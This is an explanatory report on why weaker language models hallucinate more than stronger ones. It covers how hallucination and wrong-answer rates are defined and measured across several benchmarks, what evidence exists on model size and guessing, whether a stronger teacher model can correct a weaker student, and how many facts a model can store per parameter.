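# Why weaker language models hallucinate more than stronger ones, and whether a stronger model can correct them

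## What counts as hallucination, and the two claims to be tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Much of their output is true, but sometimes a model makes up a date or a book title and states it in the same fluent tone as everything else. Researchers call this hallucination. Many people believe that smaller, less capable models hallucinate more than larger ones, and that a larger model can fix this by correcting the smaller one's answers or by training it. Each belief rests on several assumptions, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

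### Answering from memory

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that came next. Small models have a few billion parameters or fewer, and the largest have more than a trillion. The model no longer has the text after training, so when it answers a question without documents or a search engine, its facts can come only from the question and its parameters. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this task "closed-book question answering".

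"Look up" is a loose description. According to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), part of each layer of a model works like a memory made of keys and values. The text so far reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The layer compares x with each key to get a match score, then adds up the keys' values, weighted by those scores. In symbols, FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where the parameter tables K and V hold the keys and values, and f is a simple function such as one that sets negative scores to zero.

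A language model has no equivalent of the empty result that a database returns when it lacks a record. It always produces probabilities for the next word, and after a question about a birthday the likely words look like dates, whether or not the right date was in the training text. Abstention, meaning declining to answer or replying "I don't know", is another string of words that training has to make likely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

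A model can also get facts wrong when they are in the text it was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. This is an intrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the supplied text. An extrinsic hallucination is one that no supplied text supports or refutes. The paper's example is the claim that "the Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, died out in 1885. A careful reader can catch the first error by checking the article, but can't catch the second using only what is in the conversation.

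In this report, "hallucination" means a false statement presented as fact and, unless a passage says otherwise, made from memory. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition, counting an output as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the training data or with the supplied text. By that definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The two definitions mostly agree on facts that do not change, but they differ where the training text is wrong or out of date.

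### Small is not the same as weak

A model's size is its number of parameters, and its strength is how well it does on some set of tasks. Size has become a less reliable guide to strength. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Densing Law of LLMs* that the best capability per parameter among openly released models doubled about every 3.3 months, so a new model could match one twice its size from a few months earlier. On that estimate, calling a model "small" tells readers more about its hardware needs than about its ability.

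Factual knowledge seems to be an exception. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, distinguishes procedural skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, from knowledge of particular facts, and finds that newer models of a given size have better procedural skills but show no clear gain in factual knowledge. A recent small model may therefore reason better than an old large one but know fewer facts. Factual recall also depends on more than size. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which compared 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, recall rose with size, but Llama models were consistently above the trend and Gemma and Qwen models below it.

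Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one word, so their "size" can mean either the total parameter count or the active count. Li found that the total count better predicts their factual knowledge, which makes sense if a parameter can hold information even when it is not in use.

The weaker model is the less capable of two models at a given task, which here is mostly answering factual questions. It is usually weaker because it has fewer parameters, but size is not part of the definition.

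### Counting wrong answers

Comparing how often models hallucinate requires choosing a denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides a convenient set of definitions. It tests models on 6,000 difficult questions without documents or tools, and the models are told to answer only when confident. A grader puts each answer in one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

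Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and N for their sum. Then:

- accuracy = c / N
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- wrong-answer rate = i / N

The hallucination rate looks only at questions the model failed to get right, and gives the share of them on which it made a false statement instead of declining or answering in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, keeps the same definition. It measures a habit. The wrong-answer rate measures how many falsehoods a user actually meets. Since 1 − accuracy = (p + i + a) / N, multiplying by the hallucination rate cancels the middle term and leaves i / N:

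wrong-answer rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 0.15, a large one has an accuracy of 0.45, and both have a hallucination rate of 0.9. Now suppose only the small model's habit changes, and its hallucination rate falls to 0.3.

| Invented example | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 15% | 0.9 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
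| Large model | 45% | 0.9 | 49.5% | 5.5% |
| Small model, more cautious | 15% | 0.3 | 25.5% | 59.5% |

The cautious small model has learned no new facts, yet it makes about half as many false statements as the large one. The small model is wrong less often than the large one when its hallucination rate is below about 0.58 (0.495 divided by 0.85), and more often when the rate is above that. However, the cautious model gives no full answer to six questions in ten.

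A model could decline the right questions if it were well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that knows very little can still be well calibrated.

Published figures need care, because other researchers use "hallucination rate" for other fractions. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers. On their short-answer test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, declined 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 48% of attempted questions, 9% of questions it did not answer correctly, or 8% of all questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides wrong answers by all questions. It compares a model that gets 22% of questions right and 26% wrong with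 one that gets 24% right and 75% wrong. Accuracy alone would rank the second model slightly higher.

### Why a weaker model might hallucinate more

OpenAI (2025) put the first belief plainly in the system card for its models o3 and o4-mini, where it called the smaller model's poor result on questions about people expected, since smaller models "have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". That is two statements joined by "and". The reasoning that leads from one to the other, which one can call the capacity argument, has four premises:

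1. A model must store any fact that it cannot derive.
2. Smaller models store fewer facts.
3. Wrong answers arise where the fact is missing.
4. A model that is missing a fact answers anyway.

The need for storage is the least disputed of these. A model that has learned the patterns of spelling can spell words it has rarely seen, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to store each one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call such facts arbitrary and show that next-word training produces errors on them even when the training text contains no falsehoods. General knowledge helps a little. In Li's example, it might narrow a founding year to a span of some 500 years, but the model still has to store about 9 bits of information to pick out the right year.

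Smaller models have fewer parameters, so it seems they must store less. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measures storage by treating a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value and counting the bits a model would need to reproduce such triples. For example, a model with 100 million parameters that holds 220 million bits stores 2.2 bits per parameter. Capacity only limits how much a model can store, and what it has stored also depends on its training data. A small model trained on the right text may have a fact that a large model lacks because the fact rarely appeared in the large model's training data.

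The premise about missing facts is less certain, because a model may have a fact and fail to produce it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models gave correct answers more often when they reasoned first, even without new information, and that weaker models gained more from this than stronger ones. An error is an encoding failure if the model shows no sign of having stored the fact, and a recall failure if it has stored the fact but does not produce it when asked. If much of what small models get wrong is recall failure, they may still hallucinate more than large ones, but capacity would be the wrong explanation, and the errors might be easier to fix. Some errors fit neither description. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it replied 2 or 3, but the answer did not depend on a stored fact. A model can also repeat a falsehood that it stored from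 its training text.

The argument so far concerns accuracy. It bears on the hallucination rate only if models answer when they don't know, which is a separate factor in the identity above. Having few parameters doesn't force a model to guess. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say that it doesn't know, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. *KGHaluBench* (2026) includes two similarly small models that recognised the same share of topics, yet one hallucinated about twice as often because it declined less. The capacity argument doesn't require small models to guess more than large ones, but it fails if they decline so much more often that this outweighs their lower accuracy. In the worked example, where the large model guessed at a rate of 0.9, the break-even rate for the small model was 0.58.

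### Why a stronger model might correct it

Elaraby, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *HALO*, stated both beliefs early, and tried to reduce the hallucinations of a 7-billion-parameter model with answers from GPT-4. In this kind of arrangement the teacher is the model that supplies answers or training signals, and the student is the model that receives them. The hope that the teacher's help will cure the student also has four premises:

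1. The stronger model is right where the weaker one is wrong.
2. Someone or something notices the error.
3. The weaker model takes up the correction.
4. The correction lasts.

A teacher that is more accurate overall may still be wrong on the questions the student gets wrong. If the two models discussed earlier, with accuracies of 15% and 45%, answer the same 100 questions, the small model fails to answer 85 correctly. The large model answers 30 of those 85 correctly if it also gets right everything the small one does, and 45 if the two have no correct answers in common. The teacher can therefore fill between 35% and 53% of the student's gaps. Models can also share mistakes. Li found that related models give the same wrong answers to questions about rare facts often enough to reveal the relationship, and a teacher related to the student in this way would confirm its error.

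Adopting all of the large model's answers can make a student model wrong more often. The cautious student's rate of wrong answers rises from 25.5% to 49.5%, because the large model's guesses replace its refusals. The guessing student's rate falls from 76.5% to 49.5%.

Detecting the student's error is a separate problem from knowing the answer. If the teacher answers every question, no detection is needed, but there is little reason to run the student. A system that calls the teacher only when needed requires some sign that the student is wrong, and there may be no such sign when the student repeats a wrong answer with full confidence.

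Weaker models can use a correction that is supplied as text. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave small models of three sizes a passage containing the answer, and on one set of questions accuracy rose to about 2.4 times its closed-book level for the smallest and 1.9 times for the largest. However, a student that handles supplied text badly can misread a correct correction, as described earlier, and garble it. If the correction comes through training instead, the student's parameters have to change to encode the fact or the habit of declining. The usual method is distillation, in which developers train the student to match the teacher's outputs or its probabilities over next words. Developers can also train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, which is called weak-to-strong supervision. On questions of fact, this reverses the first premise, because the teacher is often wrong where its student could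 have been right.

One can test whether a correction lasts. Suppose a student gives the wrong birthday for a minor politician, then gives the right one after the teacher steps in. The tester then removes the teacher and everything it wrote, and asks again. Next, the tester rewords the question from "What is her birthday?" to "On what date was she born?" and checks whether the student answers correctly, declines to answer or gets it wrong again.

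If the student still gets the question wrong when it is reworded, the correction only masked the error. This is true even if training changed the student's parameters and it now answers the original wording correctly, because it learned only a reply to that wording. Placing the teacher's answer before the question, as Elaraby and colleagues did, can only mask an error, because it doesn't change the student's parameters. If the student now declines to answer, the correction has removed the error without adding the fact, so the student's hallucination rate is lower but its accuracy is unchanged. If the student answers both wordings correctly, the error is gone, and the student has either learned the fact or become able to produce one it had already stored. Telling these two apart would require knowing what the student had stored before the correction.

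## How hallucination changes with model size

According to the capacity argument, a smaller model will give more wrong answers than a larger one. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that larger models are more accurate. But guessing does not fall steadily with size, and in several model families the larger models guess more.

### Accuracy and guessing on hard questions

Jackson and colleagues launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. Among models with public sizes, the larger ones tended to be more accurate but were not always more reliable. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, confirmed that accuracy correlates strongly with size and that the hallucination rate does not, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

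A model can be more accurate than another and still have a much higher hallucination rate. In the launch scores, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but Jackson and colleagues gave it a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Anthropic sells as a small, cheap model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly.

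Comparing these two models reveals little about the effect of size, however, because neither company publishes their parameter counts, and the two companies train on different text and reward different behaviour. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) discusses a broader score that includes AA-Omniscience and explains that a gap between two models can't show which design choice caused it, because training data, later training, reasoning settings and the computing power used for each answer can all contribute.

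Comparisons within one family of models are better evidence. A developer usually trains the members of a family on similar text, with similar methods and at about the same time, so size accounts for more of the difference between them. Artificial Analysis gives scores for two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models (*Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026; *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, 2026) and for two models from Thinking Machines (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

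| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 12.7% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 22% | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 12.8% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 14.7% | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion | 30% | 88% | 62% |
| Inkling Small | 276 billion | 31% | 57% | 39% |
| Inkling | over 800 billion | 40% | 63% | 38% |

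In all three families, the larger model answers more questions correctly but also guesses more often on the rest. Qwen3.5 397B has about a hundred times as many parameters as the 4B model and more than twice its accuracy, but its wrong-answer rate is only 8 points lower. If it had kept the 4B model's hallucination rate of 80%, it would have answered 56% of questions wrongly instead of 62%. The extra guessing cancelled about two fifths of the reduction in wrong answers that higher accuracy would have produced. For the Inkling models, it cancelled about 70%.

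The larger models' higher hallucination rate doesn't prove that they guess more readily, because each model's rate covers only the questions it missed. The 4B model missed 87 questions in 100 and the 397B model missed 70. If the 4B model mostly declined the questions that only the 397B model could answer, the two could have guessed equally often on the questions they both missed. The published totals don't separate those questions, so they can't be used to test this.

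Even models in the same family differ in more than size. The 4B and 9B Qwen models use all their parameters on every word, while the 397B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion. The choice of questions also affects the measured gap between large and small models. Jackson and colleagues tested each candidate question on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough. This removes questions that strong models find easy, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it would be in ordinary use.

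Better reasoning does not make up for the facts a smaller model lacks. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares Qwen3.5 27B with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Both scored 42 on the company's overall index of ability. On AA-Omniscience, the net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The Qwen model scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10.

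A small model can also avoid almost all false statements. On the original edition of the test, Jackson and colleagues list MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, with the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 1%. A low rate alone is not much of an achievement, because a model that declined every question would make no false statements. Its net score would be 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

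The current edition, v1.1, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company filtered out questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores on the two editions are not directly comparable.

On v1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it answers 22% of questions wrongly, which is about 69% of those it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on about 5% of questions. Carbon therefore answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gives less than a quarter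 as many wrong answers. These results show that models near the top still differ widely in how much they guess, but not how size affects guessing, because the models' sizes are not public.

### Recognising the subject and knowing the details

*KGHaluBench* distinguishes a model with no knowledge of a subject from one that has some knowledge of it but lacks a particular fact. AA-Omniscience can't do this because it asks for one short answer. *KGHaluBench* picks a subject at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three named details. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check first compares the answer with a description of the subject from Wikipedia. If the answer appears to be about the right subject, a second check looks for each of the three details.

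On average, 54.75% of the answers attempted by models of 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to match the subject, compared with 11.91% for larger proprietary models. The error rate for details fell less steeply, by about half, from roughly 52% to 27%. Among the more capable models, about 40% of responses still contained exactly one wrong detail.

That last kind of error is harder for readers to catch. Anyone who knows the subject slightly can easily reject an answer about the wrong person, but one wrong birthplace in an otherwise accurate biography gives little reason for suspicion.

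The detail figure overstates hallucination in the sense used here, because the check counts both missing and false details as errors. The first check is also imprecise. It measures how closely the answer matches the description in wording and meaning, and it agreed with human judges about 79% of the time.

Another weakness of the headline comparison is that it sets small open models from some companies against large closed models from others. However, the full results include pairs from the same family. From Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 405B, recognition errors fell from 44% to 11% of attempted answers and the error rate for details fell from 52% to 27%, close to the averages across companies. From gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI, recognition errors fell from 50% to 23%, but detail errors fell only from 52% to 42%. Both pairs support the claim that size helps more with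 recognition than with details.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are an exception. Their recognition error rates on attempted questions were almost equal, at 8.2% and 7.7%, but GPT-5 mini declined half of the questions and GPT-5 declined a tenth. GPT-5 mini therefore made recognition errors on 4% of all questions, compared with 7% for GPT-5. Differences between companies can be even larger. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are almost the same size, but their recognition error rates were 27% and 55%.

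### Names that refer to nothing

Some questions ask about things that do not exist, and the right response is to say so or to decline. Because there is no fact to recall, every model's recall accuracy is zero, and the hallucination rate equals the wrong-answer rate. These questions therefore isolate the last premise of the capacity argument, that a model answers even when it lacks the fact.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 made-up names by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of real event names became "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no match in a collection of web pages, books, papers and code containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then asked models whether the named thing existed, what it meant, when it began or where it was found.

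They tested five sizes of Qwen 3 and two of Llama 3 on smaller sets of these names. The table shows how often each model answered as if the named thing were real, averaged over the four kinds of question.

| Model | Invented technical terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
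| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

Hallucination in the Qwen family falls steadily up to 14 billion parameters and then rises. When asked where an invented event or place was, the 14B model gave an answer 16% of the time and the 32B model 43% of the time. The larger Llama model also hallucinated more than the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to show whether Llama's rate also falls before it rises.

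The rise at 32B in the Qwen result could come from model size, from a change in training method or from both. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the company put the 32B model through its full programme of later training, but trained the models of up to 14 billion parameters largely by distillation from bigger ones. The result therefore can't establish that larger models make up plausible answers more easily because they know more related material.

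Later training can produce changes this large without changing a model's size. SaulLM, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model specialised for law, answered questions about invented legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built on. For MedGemma, a medical version of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate on invented medical terms was 47%, down from 90% for the original model. Among six popular models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the rates on the full set of names ranged from 7% to 73%, a wider spread than differences in size produced within the Qwen 3 family.

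A low hallucination rate on invented names can also be misleading. The models that most often declined questions about invented names also tended to decline more questions about common, real things, so some of their success came from general caution. Still, the results are probably relevant to real questions too. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, the rate of declining questions about invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare real names, but only 0.32 with the rate for common ones.

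### Impossible programs and invented packages

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no program could satisfy and gave them to 17 open models of 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The requests differed in why a model should refuse them. Some asked for things that mathematics rules out, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory, and a model can sometimes work out that such a task is impossible. Others named a plausible package, command or feature that did not exist. A model can't work out from general principles whether, for example, someone has published a package under a particular name.

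| Size group | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Models of 80 billion parameters or more were much better than smaller ones at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but they still treated made-up JavaScript and Rust packages as real in 85% of requests. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, did so every time. When asked to use a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist, it gave an installation command, configuration options and security advice. Such answers can do damage because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for developers to install the attacker's package.

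The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026, so some of the improvement with size may come from newer training methods. Dasu and colleagues consider the two gpt-oss models the cleanest comparison because they share a training recipe. The 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter models both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

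In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, by contrast, the larger model hallucinated less, on 37% of requests at 32 billion parameters compared with 69% at 7 billion. The gpt-oss comparison may understate the effect of size if spotting an impossible task depends mainly on computation per word, because both models are mixtures of experts and use similar numbers of parameters on each word, 3.6 and 5.1 billion. But their total parameter counts differ almost sixfold, so the comparison is still relevant to stored knowledge, which earlier evidence linked to the total.

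The difference between the two kinds of request makes sense if recognising an impossibility depends partly on reasoning. Many of the limits in the test are standard results in computer science, and a model that has learned one can apply it to a request it has never seen. No such rule covers package names. A model would have to remember the package registry well enough to notice that a name was missing, and new packages appear all the time. Models did much better when the request contained a clue. They accepted a misspelled version of a real package's name only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for an invented JavaScript package with an ordinary-looking name.

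The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 tries, so the hallucinations were not a trade-off for avoiding excessive refusals. In about a fifth of the hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. The researchers counted these answers as hallucinations, although the warnings make them less likely to mislead a careful programmer.

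### Popular misconceptions

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans released *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular myths, such as that breaking a mirror brings years of bad luck. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

The models had learned to continue text the way people write it, and a model that imitates people more closely will also repeat more of their common mistakes. Such a model may have stored the falsehood itself, so the capacity argument, which covers facts a model has failed to store, does not explain this result well.

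The tendency of larger models to be less truthful depended on how developers trained models at the time. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on *TruthfulQA* before training on human feedback, and much better afterward. This later training could teach large models to reject myths. However, the test's questions and answers have been public for years, so a current model may score high partly because it has seen them.

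### Summaries of a supplied document

A model can summarise a document without having stored the facts, because they are in the text. The capacity argument therefore does not predict that a small model must summarise badly.

Vectara, a search company, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise documents and another model checks the summaries for unsupported claims. In early 2025, GLM-4-9B-Chat, with 9 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 1.3% on this test, and GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, had 1.5%. DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 3.9%, while DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same size trained to reason at length before answering, had 14.3%. These results show that a small model could match a much larger one at this task, and that training could matter more than size. The rates are percentages of summaries, so they are not comparable with the rates for questions answered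 from memory. Vectara has since moved to longer documents, and these figures don't cover today's best models.

### Which errors shrink with size

As models get larger, they improve most clearly at recognising real subjects. They also know more details and more often notice that a task is theoretically impossible, though the larger gpt-oss model was only slightly better than the smaller one at both. Size poorly predicts whether a model will decline to answer when it lacks a fact, accept a plausible name for something that doesn't exist, or add unsupported claims to a summary.

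Within a model family, smaller models usually give more wrong answers overall, as the capacity argument predicts, but the gap is often much smaller than the difference in accuracy would suggest. In the Qwen and Inkling families on AA-Omniscience, the larger model never had a meaningfully higher wrong-answer rate than the smaller one. A larger model can give more wrong answers when the smaller one declines to answer much more often, as with GPT-5 mini, or when the questions are about things that do not exist, as with the largest Qwen 3 model. A model's small size is therefore good evidence that it knows fewer facts, but weaker evidence that it will state more falsehoods.

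## How many facts a model of a given size can store

Benchmarks show that smaller models are missing more facts, but not whether a model lacked room for a fact or the fact was missing from its training data. Researchers can distinguish the two by training models on facts that the researchers have invented or counted. Such experiments support the first two premises of the capacity argument, that a model must store any fact it can't derive and that smaller models store fewer such facts. They also show that after ordinary training, most models store far fewer facts than they could.

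### Why facts resist compression

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The earlier figure of 9 bits for a founding year comes from asking which half of the 500-year span it falls in, then which half of that half, and so on. Nine questions are enough because they can distinguish 2⁹, or 512, years. If every year is equally likely, no other set of yes-or-no questions needs noticeably fewer on average.

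The number of parameters in a model limits how many facts it can store. Suppose a model has to give the founding years of N institutions, each of which could be any of 500 years. There are 500ᴺ possible lists of answers, and the model needs a different setting of its parameters for each list. If it has P parameters with b usable bits in each, it has 2ᵇᴾ possible settings. So bP must be at least N × log₂ 500, or about 9N. A better training method can raise b, but the model still needs about 9 bits for each year.

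Facts that follow a pattern take up less of a model's capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Li and colleagues trained models on a table of real companies. The models could sometimes predict the longitude of a company they had never seen, because the company's name mentioned a region.

### Measuring bits per parameter

*Physics of Language Models* used invented people so that the researchers knew exactly how much information the training text contained. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. The birth date takes 16 bits to store, and all six attributes together take 47.6 bits. The model also has to learn which names are in use. The names came from a pool of 160 million, so picking out a million of them takes about log₂(160), or 7.3 bits per person.

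A model that has learned these facts imperfectly gets partial credit, according to how much probability it gives the correct text. In symbols, the number of bits stored per parameter is

R = N × [log₂(N₀ / eᵖ) + log₂(S₀ / e^q)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the pool of names, S₀ the number of possible sets of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The losses p and q measure how improbable the model found the correct names and attributes. For a perfect model, q is zero and p is ln N, which gives back the full 7.3 and 47.6 bits in the example.

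The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model design, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The best models at each size stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they were deep or wide, and none stored more than 2.3. After training on questions about half the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half, so they had not just memorised sentences.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence held 704 bits and had no meaning or pattern that could help a model memorize it. They then calculated how much space they would save by using the model to compress the sequences. As they added sequences, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of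 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision didn't hold extra data.

The two figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues counted every bit of the training data, while the biography experiments counted only the facts, although the models had to learn the surrounding English too. The training set-up also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a test like Morris and colleagues' on another family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter varied between experiments, but in all three, capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size.

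Lu and colleagues found the same proportionality with real facts. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could learn while getting at least 95% right. A line fitted to their small models correctly predicted the capacity of one about eight times larger. They extended a similar line for Wikidata and estimated that learning all of its roughly 15 billion facts would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 passes through the data. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had half a billion parameters.

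Models also waste space on facts that they could in principle work out from others. When Lu and colleagues trained a model to name a company's legal representative and the company each representative belonged to, it stored the two directions as if they were unrelated facts. Models also stored the difference between two companies' longitudes as if it were unrelated to the longitudes themselves. They did save space on closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type.

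### The ceiling at 1 billion and 70 billion parameters

These rates give a rough upper limit on how many facts a model of a given size can store. The last row of the table assumes that identifying an institution takes 21 bits on top of the 9 for its founding year. The 21 is invented, but it shows how much the bits needed for names can affect the limit.

| | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
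|---|---|---|
| Storage at 2 bits per parameter | 2 billion bits | 140 billion bits |
| Storage at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 billion bits | 252 billion bits |
| Founding years alone, at 2 bits per parameter | 222 million | 15.6 billion |
| Names and founding years, at 2 bits per parameter | 67 million | 4.7 billion |

No real model would reach these numbers, because it also has to store grammar, programming languages and everything else it learns. The 2-bit rate also requires training on each fact many times, about 1,000 in *Physics of Language Models*, usually in different wording. After 100 exposures, the models in that paper stored about 1 bit per parameter.

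Compressing a trained model can further reduce how many facts it stores. Cutting each parameter to 8 bits made almost no difference to how much knowledge the models held, but cutting it to 4 bits left only about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Developers often use 4-bit versions to fit models onto laptops and phones, so some small models may also lose facts after training.

### Obscure facts in released models

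The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. Li used Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a test published in April 2026 and later revised, to look for the same relationship in released models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many of the harder ones require the founding date of an institution, or a computer scientist's field and one piece of supporting evidence, such as the title of a paper.

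Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six increasingly capable models. A question is in the third tier, for example, if a 32-billion-parameter model can answer it and a 7-billion-parameter model can't. None of the six models could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy, even though the models came from 19 developers.

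Storage rises in direct proportion to a model's size, but accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, probably because obscure facts far outnumber famous ones. Each more obscure tier contains many more facts than the one before, so a model needs several times the storage to gain the same number of points on a test that weights every tier equally.

Li's choice of questions probably makes the fit look better than it should. He dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller model on the ladder had answered them and a larger one had not, which favours questions that larger models are more likely to answer. SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, wasn't filtered this way and gave a similar R² of 0.90, though only for ten models.

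As mentioned earlier, Li found that newer models of a given size reason better but show no clear gain in factual knowledge. The table below quantifies this by showing how quickly scores rose on several tests after he adjusted for model size.

| Test | What it mainly requires | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about difficult science questions | 2.0 points |
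| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge and some reasoning | 0.6 points |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | Recall of particular facts | 0.1 points |
| SimpleQA | Recall of particular facts | Less than 0.1 points |

At that rate, a model of fixed size would gain about 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year. On Li's test, the gain over nearly three years of releases was too small to distinguish from zero. If factual recall had followed the Densing Law, under which capability per parameter doubles every few months, the gain would have been about ten times as large.

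A model can store reasoning compactly because one method can solve many problems, and a better training recipe may teach that method to a smaller model. Facts such as the opening dates of bridges are harder to store compactly, because knowing one date doesn't help a model work out another.

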